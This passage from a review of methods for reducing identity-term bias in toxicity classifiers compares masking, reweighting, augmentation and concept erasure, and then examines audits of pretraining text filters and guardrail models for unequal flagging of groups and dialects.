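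Masking lowered macro F1 by about 2 points on other platforms, and by as much as 6 points for a classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront. Fewer false flags alone would raise F1, so the classifiers must have made more errors of other kinds. These errors may well include missed hate against the named groups, but the paper reports no false negative rates.

### Masking the words around it

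Masking identity terms did almost nothing to reduce bias in the experiments of Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*. They fine-tuned BERT on Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments and tested it partly on template sentences. The original classifier flagged almost every harmless template containing "gay" or "homosexual". Masking about 50 identity terms in the training data ("scrubbing" in the paper) did not lower that rate for either word.

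Panda and colleagues suspect that pretraining is responsible. BERT learns by guessing hidden words from their context, which ties each identity term to the words that often appear near it. These neighbours can then act as proxies during fine-tuning. Their method, D-BIAS, therefore masks the proxies as well. It scores how closely each word x is tied to an identity term y:

score = ln[P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −ln P(x and y)

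D-BIAS scores how strongly each word is associated with each identity term. The score is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that "gay" appears in 100 of 10,000 sentences, "lesbian" in 50, and both in 25. That is 50 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a score of 0.65. D-BIAS masks every word whose score with any identity term exceeds a threshold, which the developer chooses by accuracy on validation data.

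The table shows averages over five training runs. The false positive rates are averages across identity terms. For real comments, they cover only terms with at least ten test comments.

| Training data | False positive rate, templates | False positive rate, real comments | Accuracy, all real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.3% | 3.6% | 98.43% |
| Identity terms masked | 7.7% | 3.4% | 98.44% |
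| 30% of words masked at random | 7.7% | 4.9% | 98.39% |
| D-BIAS | 1.8% | 1.7% | 98.05% |

Random masking did not help, so the benefit of D-BIAS comes from which words it masks. For templates with "gay", Panda and colleagues report a new false positive rate of 38% in the text and about 18% in a figure caption. Either way, the rate fell by more than 60%. The lower rate fits their reported accuracy of 83% better, because half of the templates are toxic and a false positive rate of 38% would limit accuracy to 81%.

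If 18% is correct, the classifier also missed about 16% of the toxic templates with "gay", whereas the original had missed almost none. It very probably missed more abuse in real comments too, because average accuracy on comments that mention an identity term fell from 90.7% to 89.8% even though false positives fell. The choice of proxies may explain this. The words most closely tied to "gay" include "sexuality" and "lesbian", but also "die", "sucks" and several slurs, and training without these words removes some of the best evidence of abuse.

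It is unclear why masking the terms worked for Ramponi and Tonelli but not for Panda and colleagues. The placeholder or the word list may explain the difference, but neither explanation has been tested directly. Panda and colleagues used BERT's standard symbol for a hidden word, which BERT learns to fill in from context during pretraining, so it could still infer the missing term. But they saw no significant difference when they used an underscore instead. Their word list also differed from Ramponi and Tonelli's, which came from the training posts and included plurals such as "jews" and "muslims".

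Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, removed gendered words from the training data for a different task, judging whether film reviews are positive, and found no clear benefit. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on 25,000 reviews, with and without the words on three lists, the longest of which had 341 pairs. To measure bias, they rewrote each test review in an all-male and an all-female version and compared the models' scores for the two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

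Removal reduced the average difference between the two versions in 10 of the 21 combinations of model and list, increased it in 9 and left it unchanged in 2. The two ALBERT models, compact relatives of BERT, improved on every list, while BERT-base got worse on every list. Balancing the data with male and female copies of each review showed no clear pattern either. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came mainly from pretraining. The differences were small to begin with, between 0.002 and 0.017, and removal had little to correct if gendered words hardly predicted the ratings in the training reviews.

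Removing the words also had little effect on BERT-base's accuracy, which went from 81.8% to 82.1% with the longest list. However, Jentzsch and Turan removed the same words from the test reviews, so these figures don't measure how the model trained without those words would perform on ordinary text.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues kept the existing comments and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to supply more non-toxic uses of the most affected identity terms. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. The additions enlarged the training set by only 3.6% and brought the share of toxic examples for each affected term into line with the overall share. Dixon and colleagues did this balancing separately for texts of different lengths because toxic comments tend to be short.

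Correcting an imbalance this way takes more examples than deletion does. About 498 of the 868 Wikipedia comments with "gay" are toxic. Bringing the toxic share down to the overall 9.6% takes about 4,300 extra harmless texts:

498 / 0.096 − 868 ≈ 4,300

Balanced subsampling would reach the same share by deleting about 460 toxic comments. Adding texts instead keeps every example of abuse in the training data, and the extra texts are cheap because nobody has to be paid to label them.

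As a control, Dixon and colleagues trained another network with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. The table compares both networks with the original and with a reweighted network that Zhang and colleagues later trained using the same code. Each gap, measured on templates, is the average absolute difference between the error rate for each of 50 terms and the overall rate.

| Training on Wikipedia comments | AUC on real comments | Average false positive gap | Average false negative gap |
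|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.960 | 14.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Random passages added | 0.957 | 15.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Harmless passages with identity terms added | 0.959 | 10.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Reweighting | 0.956 | 9.6 points | 5.0 points |

These averages are based on the sums that Zhang and colleagues quote. The sums in Dixon and colleagues' paper are ten times larger, probably because they add up ten training runs. A sum of 74 is impossible for one network, since it would combine only 50 differences of at most 1 each.

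The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the added text, not its volume. The false negative gap narrowed slightly, even though adding only harmless text could have taught the network to miss abuse that names a group. The false positive gap remained large, at more than 10 points per term, possibly because encyclopedia articles are written differently from comments. The network may have learned that "gay" is harmless mainly in formal prose.

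Zhang and colleagues repeated the remedy on the 1.8 million Civil Comments, adding 15,249 comments from the Wikipedia data. The average false positive gap fell from 6.2 points to 0.4, and AUC stayed at 0.928. The false negative gap fell only from 6.6 points to 6.2.

### Reweighting

Reweighting corrects the same imbalance without any new text. Zhang and colleagues give each comment this weight:

weight = P(label) / P(label | identity mentioned)

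A toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 ≈ 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426 ≈ 2.12. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785. The total is still 868, but the toxic share falls to 9.6%, the same as in the whole dataset.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, on average, training with these weights minimises the same loss as training on their ideal dataset, in which identity and toxicity are unrelated. The proof assumes that only the label and the identity affected which comments entered the real dataset, and that prejudice did not change how often people mention each group. If the data over-represent a particular kind of abuse against gay people, the weights don't correct for that, because every toxic comment containing "gay" gets the same weight.

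Unequal weights also waste some of the data. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 868² / 1,680 ≈ 450

Balanced subsampling would keep all 370 harmless comments and 39 toxic ones, 409 in total. By this measure, reweighting is only slightly better than subsampling, but both are far better than sentence removal, which leaves no comments with the word.

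On Wikipedia comments, reweighting did slightly better than the added passages on both gaps and slightly worse on AUC. On Civil Comments, it cut the average false positive gap from 6.2 points to 0.2, while AUC fell from 0.928 to 0.922. After reweighting, the network flagged 0.1% of harmless templates, down from 3.5%, which leaves little room for differences between groups. It also missed slightly fewer toxic templates, 6.1% instead of 6.8%, so the drop in false positives did not come from missing more abuse.

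AUC fell more on a small dataset of 12,097 tweets labelled as sexist or normal, from 0.920 to 0.897. All these networks were small and had no pretraining beyond word vectors. Surana's 2026 results with DistilBERT show that reweighting can also change the behaviour of a pretrained model.

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, reweighted tweets based on the two-word phrases they contain instead of identity terms. For example, if 30 of the 40 tweets with a phrase are racist, tripling the weight of the other 10 lowers the weighted racist share from 75% to 50%. They computed weights to reduce such imbalances across all phrases at once, with a penalty on large weights. Phrases containing "islam" and "muslims" were among those most strongly associated with the racist class in one of their two datasets.

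Macro F1 for BERT fell from 81 to 78 on that dataset and from 91 to 86 on the other, relative losses of 3.7% and 5.5%. Mozafari and colleagues explain that the test tweets contain the same links between phrases and labels as the training tweets. A classifier that stops relying on these links, even misleading ones, therefore labels fewer test tweets correctly. In the Wikipedia data, for example, a classifier that flags every comment containing "gay" is right for 57% of those comments without judging their content.

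The same reasoning applies to sentence removal and every other remedy, so a small drop on an ordinary test set does not prove that a classifier has become either worse or better. Precision and recall both fell after reweighting, and some of the new errors could come from losing phrases that do indicate hate. Distinguishing these errors from those caused by losing the false association would require a test set without that association.

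Mozafari and colleagues checked for racial bias with 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in white-aligned English. The table shows the share of tweets that the classifiers assigned to each class.

| Class | Before: African American / white-aligned | After: African American / white-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 4.9% / 0.5% | 2.8% / 0.7% | 10.6 → 3.7 |
| Sexism | 16.2% / 5.5% | 23.6% / 9.2% | 2.9 → 2.6 |
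| Hate | 5.8% / 2.6% | 4.3% / 3.1% | 2.2 → 1.4 |
| Offensive | 36% / 14.3% | 19.3% / 10.6% | 2.5 → 1.8 |

The ratio fell for every class, but the gap for sexism widened from about 11 to 14 points because the classifier flagged more tweets in both dialects. The 23.6% is calculated from the published ratio. The tweets had no human labels for hate or offence, so the table shows flagging rates for each dialect, not error rates.

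### Swapping one group for another

Counterfactual augmentation repeats each insult and each harmless remark with several groups' names, which gives the classifier examples of both uses. The copies can be nonsensical, such as "He gives birth", an example from Zhang and colleagues. On the sexist tweets, adding 2,723 gender-swapped copies narrowed both error gaps more than reweighting did and reduced AUC on real tweets by less, from 0.920 to 0.911. But the classifier trained on the swapped data was worse than the reweighted one at recognising sexism in templates, with an AUC of 0.651 compared with 0.686.

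In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) applied swapping to Civil Comments. They turned comments about black people into comments about white and Asian people, did the same for comments about white and Asian people, and swapped between gender and religious groups in the same way. AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.837 for BERT, from 0.851 to 0.873 for RoBERTa and from 0.847 to 0.848 for ALBERT.

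Most of the gaps between groups narrowed. For religion, the gap in the share of toxic comments caught fell from 16 points to 0.3 for RoBERTa and from 6.3 to 1.1 for BERT. The results for race were less consistent, and BERT's gap on this measure grew from 0.2 to 1.9 points.

Elsafoury and colleagues made their test comments by the same kind of swapping they used on the training data. The new classifiers had therefore trained on text that resembled the test, which may explain part of their gain in both fairness and AUC. The unedited models often had quite different gaps on the original test comments than on the swapped ones.

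They also tried generating toxic examples until about half the comments for each group were toxic. AUC fell to between 0.816 and 0.842, and the gaps changed inconsistently. They attribute the lower AUC to the models flagging more comments. Flagging more comments could lower AUC only if they calculated it from yes-or-no predictions, as Reichert and colleagues may have done.

### Whether each remedy helps on the other's measure

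Swapping groups in the test comments measures something different from comparing the comments people write about each group. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, examined both with classifiers that predict occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. For the biographies of people in one occupation, the two gaps are:

statistical gap = P(correct | woman's biography) − P(correct | man's biography)

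causal gap = P(correct | gendered words made female) − P(correct | gendered words made male)

The statistical gap compares different people, whose biographies may differ in many ways, whereas the causal gap measures only the effect of the gendered words by comparing two versions of the same biography. For a few occupations, including DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs.

Chen and colleagues showed the difference by setting the weights of all gendered words in a logistic regression to zero. The causal gap became exactly zero for every occupation, because the classifier could no longer tell the two versions apart. The statistical gap remained for most occupations, because other words still differed between women's and men's biographies. Word removal has the same limit, since it can make a classifier ignore the listed words without making its errors equal across groups.

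Resampling and reweighting reduced the statistical gap most, while counterfactual augmentation reduced the causal gap most, as each was designed to do. Counterfactual augmentation was not effective at reducing the statistical gap in BERT, and some methods widened the gap they were not designed to reduce. Combining the two approaches gave the best overall results.

Wang and colleagues found the same conflict for toxicity in 2025, when counterfactual augmentation made BERT's scores depend much less on race but widened the gaps in its error rates. A developer who tests swapping only on swapped sentences will therefore tend to overestimate how much it helps. Elsafoury and colleagues' evaluation is open to this criticism, although they used both error rates and changes in score.

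### Erasing the group from the model's representation

BERT represents a comment as a list of 768 numbers, and concept erasure tries to remove information about a group from that list. It finds a direction v, of length 1, along which the representations of different groups differ, then subtracts the part of each representation h that lies along it:

edited h = h − (h · v) × v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the edited version of h is (0, 4). The method leaves the training comments unchanged, but it also removes anything else the model stores along v. That may include information about toxicity, since toxicity and identity are correlated in the training data.

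Elsafoury and colleagues used a method called SentDebias to erase information about gender, race or religion from a classifier. Erasing it before fine-tuning barely changed AUC, but in most cases didn't make the classifier fairer. Erasing it after fine-tuning brought most of the gaps between groups close to zero, but AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. A classifier that no longer recognises toxicity makes similar errors for every group, so the small gaps are not a useful gain in fairness.

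Other methods reduce accuracy much less. INLP repeatedly trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the representation and removes the direction it used. R-LACE searches for the direction whose removal best prevents such predictions. The table shows Panda and colleagues' comparison on biographies in 28 occupations. The gap is the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference between women and men in the share of biographies classified correctly. This measure gives large differences more weight.

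| Method | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0% | 14.5 points |
| Masking gendered words | 85.9% | 10.3 points |
| D-BIAS | 84.4% | 8.8 points |
| 30% of words masked at random | 85.4% | 11.0 points |
| INLP | 85.0% | 11.3 points |
| R-LACE, one direction removed | 85.1% | 11.7 points |

INLP and R-LACE each lowered accuracy by about 1 point and narrowed the gap by about 3 points. Masking the gendered words narrowed the gap more, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even random masking did slightly better than both erasure methods, so it is hard to attribute their gains on this test to removing gender in particular. However, Panda and colleagues copied the INLP and R-LACE results from an earlier paper, so small differences could come from the training procedure.

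The loss is much larger with SentDebias, possibly because INLP and R-LACE train a new final layer on the edited representations, which lets the classifier adapt to what is missing. But Greco and colleagues got low F1 scores with INLP, so retraining that layer does not guarantee good results.

### The methods side by side

The table gives one main result for each method. The first row repeats Bikkanur and Zorian's results for comparison. The datasets and measures differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Only Greco and colleagues tested sentence removal and word edits in the same set-up, and they reported no error rates by group.

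| Method and source | Training data kept | Effect on disparity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal, Bikkanur and Zorian | No comments labelled as mentioning a group | For gay people, BPSN 0.87 → 0.94 but BNSP 0.97 → 0.93 | AUC 0.970 → 0.973 |
| Deleting the terms, Ramponi and Tonelli | All posts, without the terms | False positive rate on other platforms 23.6% → 17.2% | Macro F1 64.0 → 62.6 |
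| Masking the terms, Ramponi and Tonelli | All posts, with a marker for the terms | False positive rate on other platforms 23.6% → 11.8% | Macro F1 64.0 → 62.0 |
| Masking terms and proxies, Panda and colleagues | All comments, without the terms or closely tied words | False positive rate on real comments 3.6% → 1.7% | Accuracy 98.43% → 98.05% |
| Adding harmless text, Dixon and colleagues | All comments, plus 4,620 passages | Average false positive gap 14.8 → 10.6 points | AUC 0.960 → 0.959 |
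| Reweighting by identity, Zhang and colleagues | All comments, with unequal weights | Average false positive gap 14.8 → 9.6 points | AUC 0.960 → 0.956 |
| Reweighting by phrase, Mozafari and colleagues | All tweets, with unequal weights | Ratio of "offensive" labels between dialects 2.5 → 1.8 | Macro F1 91 → 86 |
| Swapping groups, Elsafoury and colleagues | All comments, plus swapped copies | RoBERTa's gap in toxic comments caught, by religion, 16 → 0.3 points | AUC 0.851 → 0.873 |
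| Erasure with INLP, Panda and colleagues | All biographies | Gap between women and men 14.5 → 11.3 points | Accuracy 86.0% → 85.0% |
| Erasure after fine-tuning, Elsafoury and colleagues | All comments | Most gaps close to zero | AUC about 0.5, equal to guessing |

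## Audits of filtered text collections and of moderation systems in use

The remedies compared so far apply to labelled training sets. Builders of large language models delete far more text, and they do so to stop models from producing abuse or pornography rather than to reduce bias. Before pretraining, they remove web pages that contain listed words or that a classifier scores as toxic. These pages have no labels, so there are no classes to balance. The filters still show what happens when deletion disproportionately removes text about particular groups.

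None of the audits below isolates the effect of removing identity-term sentences from a classifier's training set. The filters mostly target slurs, sexual words and toxic pages, not neutral words such as "Muslim". They also change a language model's pretraining data, not the labelled examples used to train a classifier.

### The word list behind C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its makers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep them out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this step.

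The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and one such word deletes the whole page. Sentence removal has the same weakness when a "sentence" is a whole comment.

The filter deleted much text that its makers did not intend to remove. Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

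To find which groups lost the most text, one audit searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and used a simpler version of the D-BIAS score to measure how much more often than chance each appeared in deleted pages. Words for sexual orientation scored highest, above words for racial and ethnic groups. "Heterosexual" was among the high-scoring words, so the cause is probably that pages about sexual orientation also tend to use sexual words, including "sex" itself.

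Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Even for these two words, the list therefore mostly removed the pages it was meant to remove, but it also deleted many harmless ones. Both percentages are rough because the sample had only 50 pages.

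The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to a variety of English with a program trained on tweets and census data. The list deleted 42% of the pages assigned to African American English, 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those assigned to white-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same program and found a similar loss. The program labelled 447,032 pages as African American English without the word list and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%. But three native speakers who checked 1,054 of these texts found features of the dialect in fewer than half, whatever the program's level of confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. The 42% loss was also measured on pages the program assigned to the dialect, so it is only a rough guide to the loss of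 genuine African American English.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English, especially in song lyrics and social media posts. A developer who checks only for identity terms would miss this loss, because dialect reflects who wrote a text rather than whom it mentions.

### Seven filters on the same text

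Many language model developers now use other filters besides word lists, and they often give few details about them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches, including toxicity classifiers, website blacklists and selection of pages that resemble trusted sources. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mentioned no filter for harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have lost interest in such filters and now rely more on training after pretraining. The reports they list date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may differ.

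They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter would delete.

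| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
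| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's word list deleted mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Overall, the word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier examined removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. They write that this is always the case, but it does not hold for every subgroup. Hatebase deleted mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women, and Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial women and men at similar rates.

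Some of the difference arises because the filters removed text they were designed to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions were deleted, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. For men, the most common occupations were much the same before and after filtering. An unequal deletion rate therefore doesn't prove that a filter is deleting text wrongly, although the remaining text still contains less about the group with the higher rate.

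Other deletions were plainly mistaken. One of the five Hatebase entries that matched most often was "married to", and filtering on it would delete ordinary biographical sentences. The most frequent match from C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's name.

The effect on the collection as a whole is also smaller than the deletion rates suggest. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with C4's word list. Selecting pages that resemble those linked on Reddit has a larger, opposite effect. It raises women's share to 24.7% because it deletes much more text, and more of that text is about men.

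These similarity filters are meant to select well-written pages, and they are poor at removing toxic ones. The Wikipedia version deleted about 15% of all sentences but kept at least 90% of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged. The Reddit version deleted 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of the flagged ones. Both versions kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall.

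Quality filters may also affect some groups' language more than toxicity filters do. *SLAyiNG* (2025) introduces a dataset of queer slang and tests a language model trained on Dolma, a large public text collection. The model predicted a slang term better when examples of the term scored higher on Dolma's quality filter, but their toxicity scores made no significant difference. This suggests that the quality filter removed more of the slang than the toxicity filter did, but the evidence is only a correlation, and text that scores well on quality may be easier to predict anyway.

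Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with Wikidata entries, and more than three-quarters of the mentions were of men. A sentence about "gay people" or "a Muslim neighbour" would not count because it names nobody. Their results therefore show how filters treat text about public figures, and filters may treat text that contains identity terms differently. They also did not train any models, so they did not test whether the missing text changes a model's behaviour.

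### Models trained on filtered text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers pretrained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, most of which left out pages above a certain toxicity score. They then tested how well each model recognised toxic text, using four labelled datasets, and how much toxic text it produced.

The table shows results for two of the four datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about minority groups, and DynaHate contains examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The last two columns show the average change in recognition across all four and the change in toxic output, both relative to the model trained on all the text.

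| Text deleted | Text kept | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 4 | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | – | – |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 90.6 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 90.5 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52% |
| Pages with a word on C4's list | 79% | 90.7 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −26% |
| The least toxic pages | 92% | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +16% |

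Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The loss was small except with the strictest filter, and most of it was on DynaHate. Scores on ToxiGen, the dataset most directly about minority groups, fell by less than one point.

The experiment had no control that deleted the same amount of text at random, so some of the loss could have come from having less data. Two other results suggest that the content of the deleted text mattered more than the amount. Deleting the least toxic 8% of the text improved recognition on all four datasets, and quality filters improved it even when they removed more than half the text.

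In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern by adding toxic text instead of deleting it. They pretrained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total, and they trained two models on each mix. The models recognised toxicity in ToxiGen better as the share of 4chan posts rose. Models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 20.1 billion, which may have contributed to the improvement.

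Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal representations. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on the most 4chan posts than for the one trained on none. A clearer internal representation makes toxicity easier to suppress. The models trained with 4chan posts initially produced more toxic text than the others, but they produced less once Li and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity as they generated text, at least up to a moderate share of 4chan posts.

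*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons kept models from learning the subject, even when people later tried to teach it to them. Filtering out toxic text has not given such lasting protection. The paper speculates that this is because a model needs precise knowledge to help with a weapon but very little to produce rude text.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that deleting toxic text can still reduce stereotyping in small language models. It also tested having a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrite the toxic sentences without the toxicity instead of deleting them. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases. These results are compatible with the other two experiments, because a model can express fewer stereotypes and also be worse at recognising abuse.

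### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Current moderation systems still flag some harmless text more often when it mentions certain groups, but the size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In Wang and Song's comparison of identical statements, the most tightly controlled test, GLM-5.3-Flash still had a small excess of false flags on harmless statements about Black people. Jin and colleagues also found in 2025 that hate speech detectors give higher scores to texts that mention certain identities, according to *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025).

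In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Perspective API flagged almost the same share of mentions for each group, between 0.11% and 0.13%. But they counted only text that scored at least 0.8, and they looked at mentions of named people. Gaps could be larger on a website that uses a lower threshold, particularly for comments that contain identity terms.

The largest differences come from an audit of guardrail models, which developers run alongside a chatbot to block harmful prompts and answers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrail models and four pretraining filters on the same sentences from Common Crawl. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark. The table shows how often five of these systems flagged sentences that mention cisgender or transgender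 people.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |

Among sentences that at least one of the four pretraining filters had already flagged, all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. These are not the rates for ordinary text. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged.

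This selection also makes the gaps hard to interpret. In the selected sentences, mentions of transgender people appeared with a word from C4's mostly sexual list much more often than mentions of cisgender people did. Suppose a guardrail ignores gender and flags 60% of sentences with a listed word and 10% of the others. It would then flag:

cisgender: 0.485 × 60% + 0.515 × 10% ≈ 34%

transgender: 0.768 × 60% + 0.232 × 10% ≈ 48%

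These rates are almost the same as MD-Judge's, so its gap could come entirely from the sexual words. Those words do not fully explain Llama Guard's gap. A system that responded only to the listed words and flagged 21.5% of the cisgender sentences could flag at most 34% of the transgender ones, but Llama Guard flagged 38.1%. The rest of the gap could come from bias against transgender people or from other differences in content, such as how explicit the sentences were.

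The figures for Central Americans require even more caution, because 99.3% of the sentences that mention them contained a word from C4's list, so many may come from pornographic websites. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of these sentences, compared with 26.2% for other regions, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1%.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One flagged sentence they would have kept describes a film character as an African American drag queen, probably based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

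These percentages are not false positive rates, because the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. Such borderline cases are more likely to be harmless than sentences that every system flags. The students also decided whether to remove a document from a text collection, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it, so they could reasonably keep a hateful sentence in training data even if a chatbot should never send it to a user. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because they would have kept most of the sentences.
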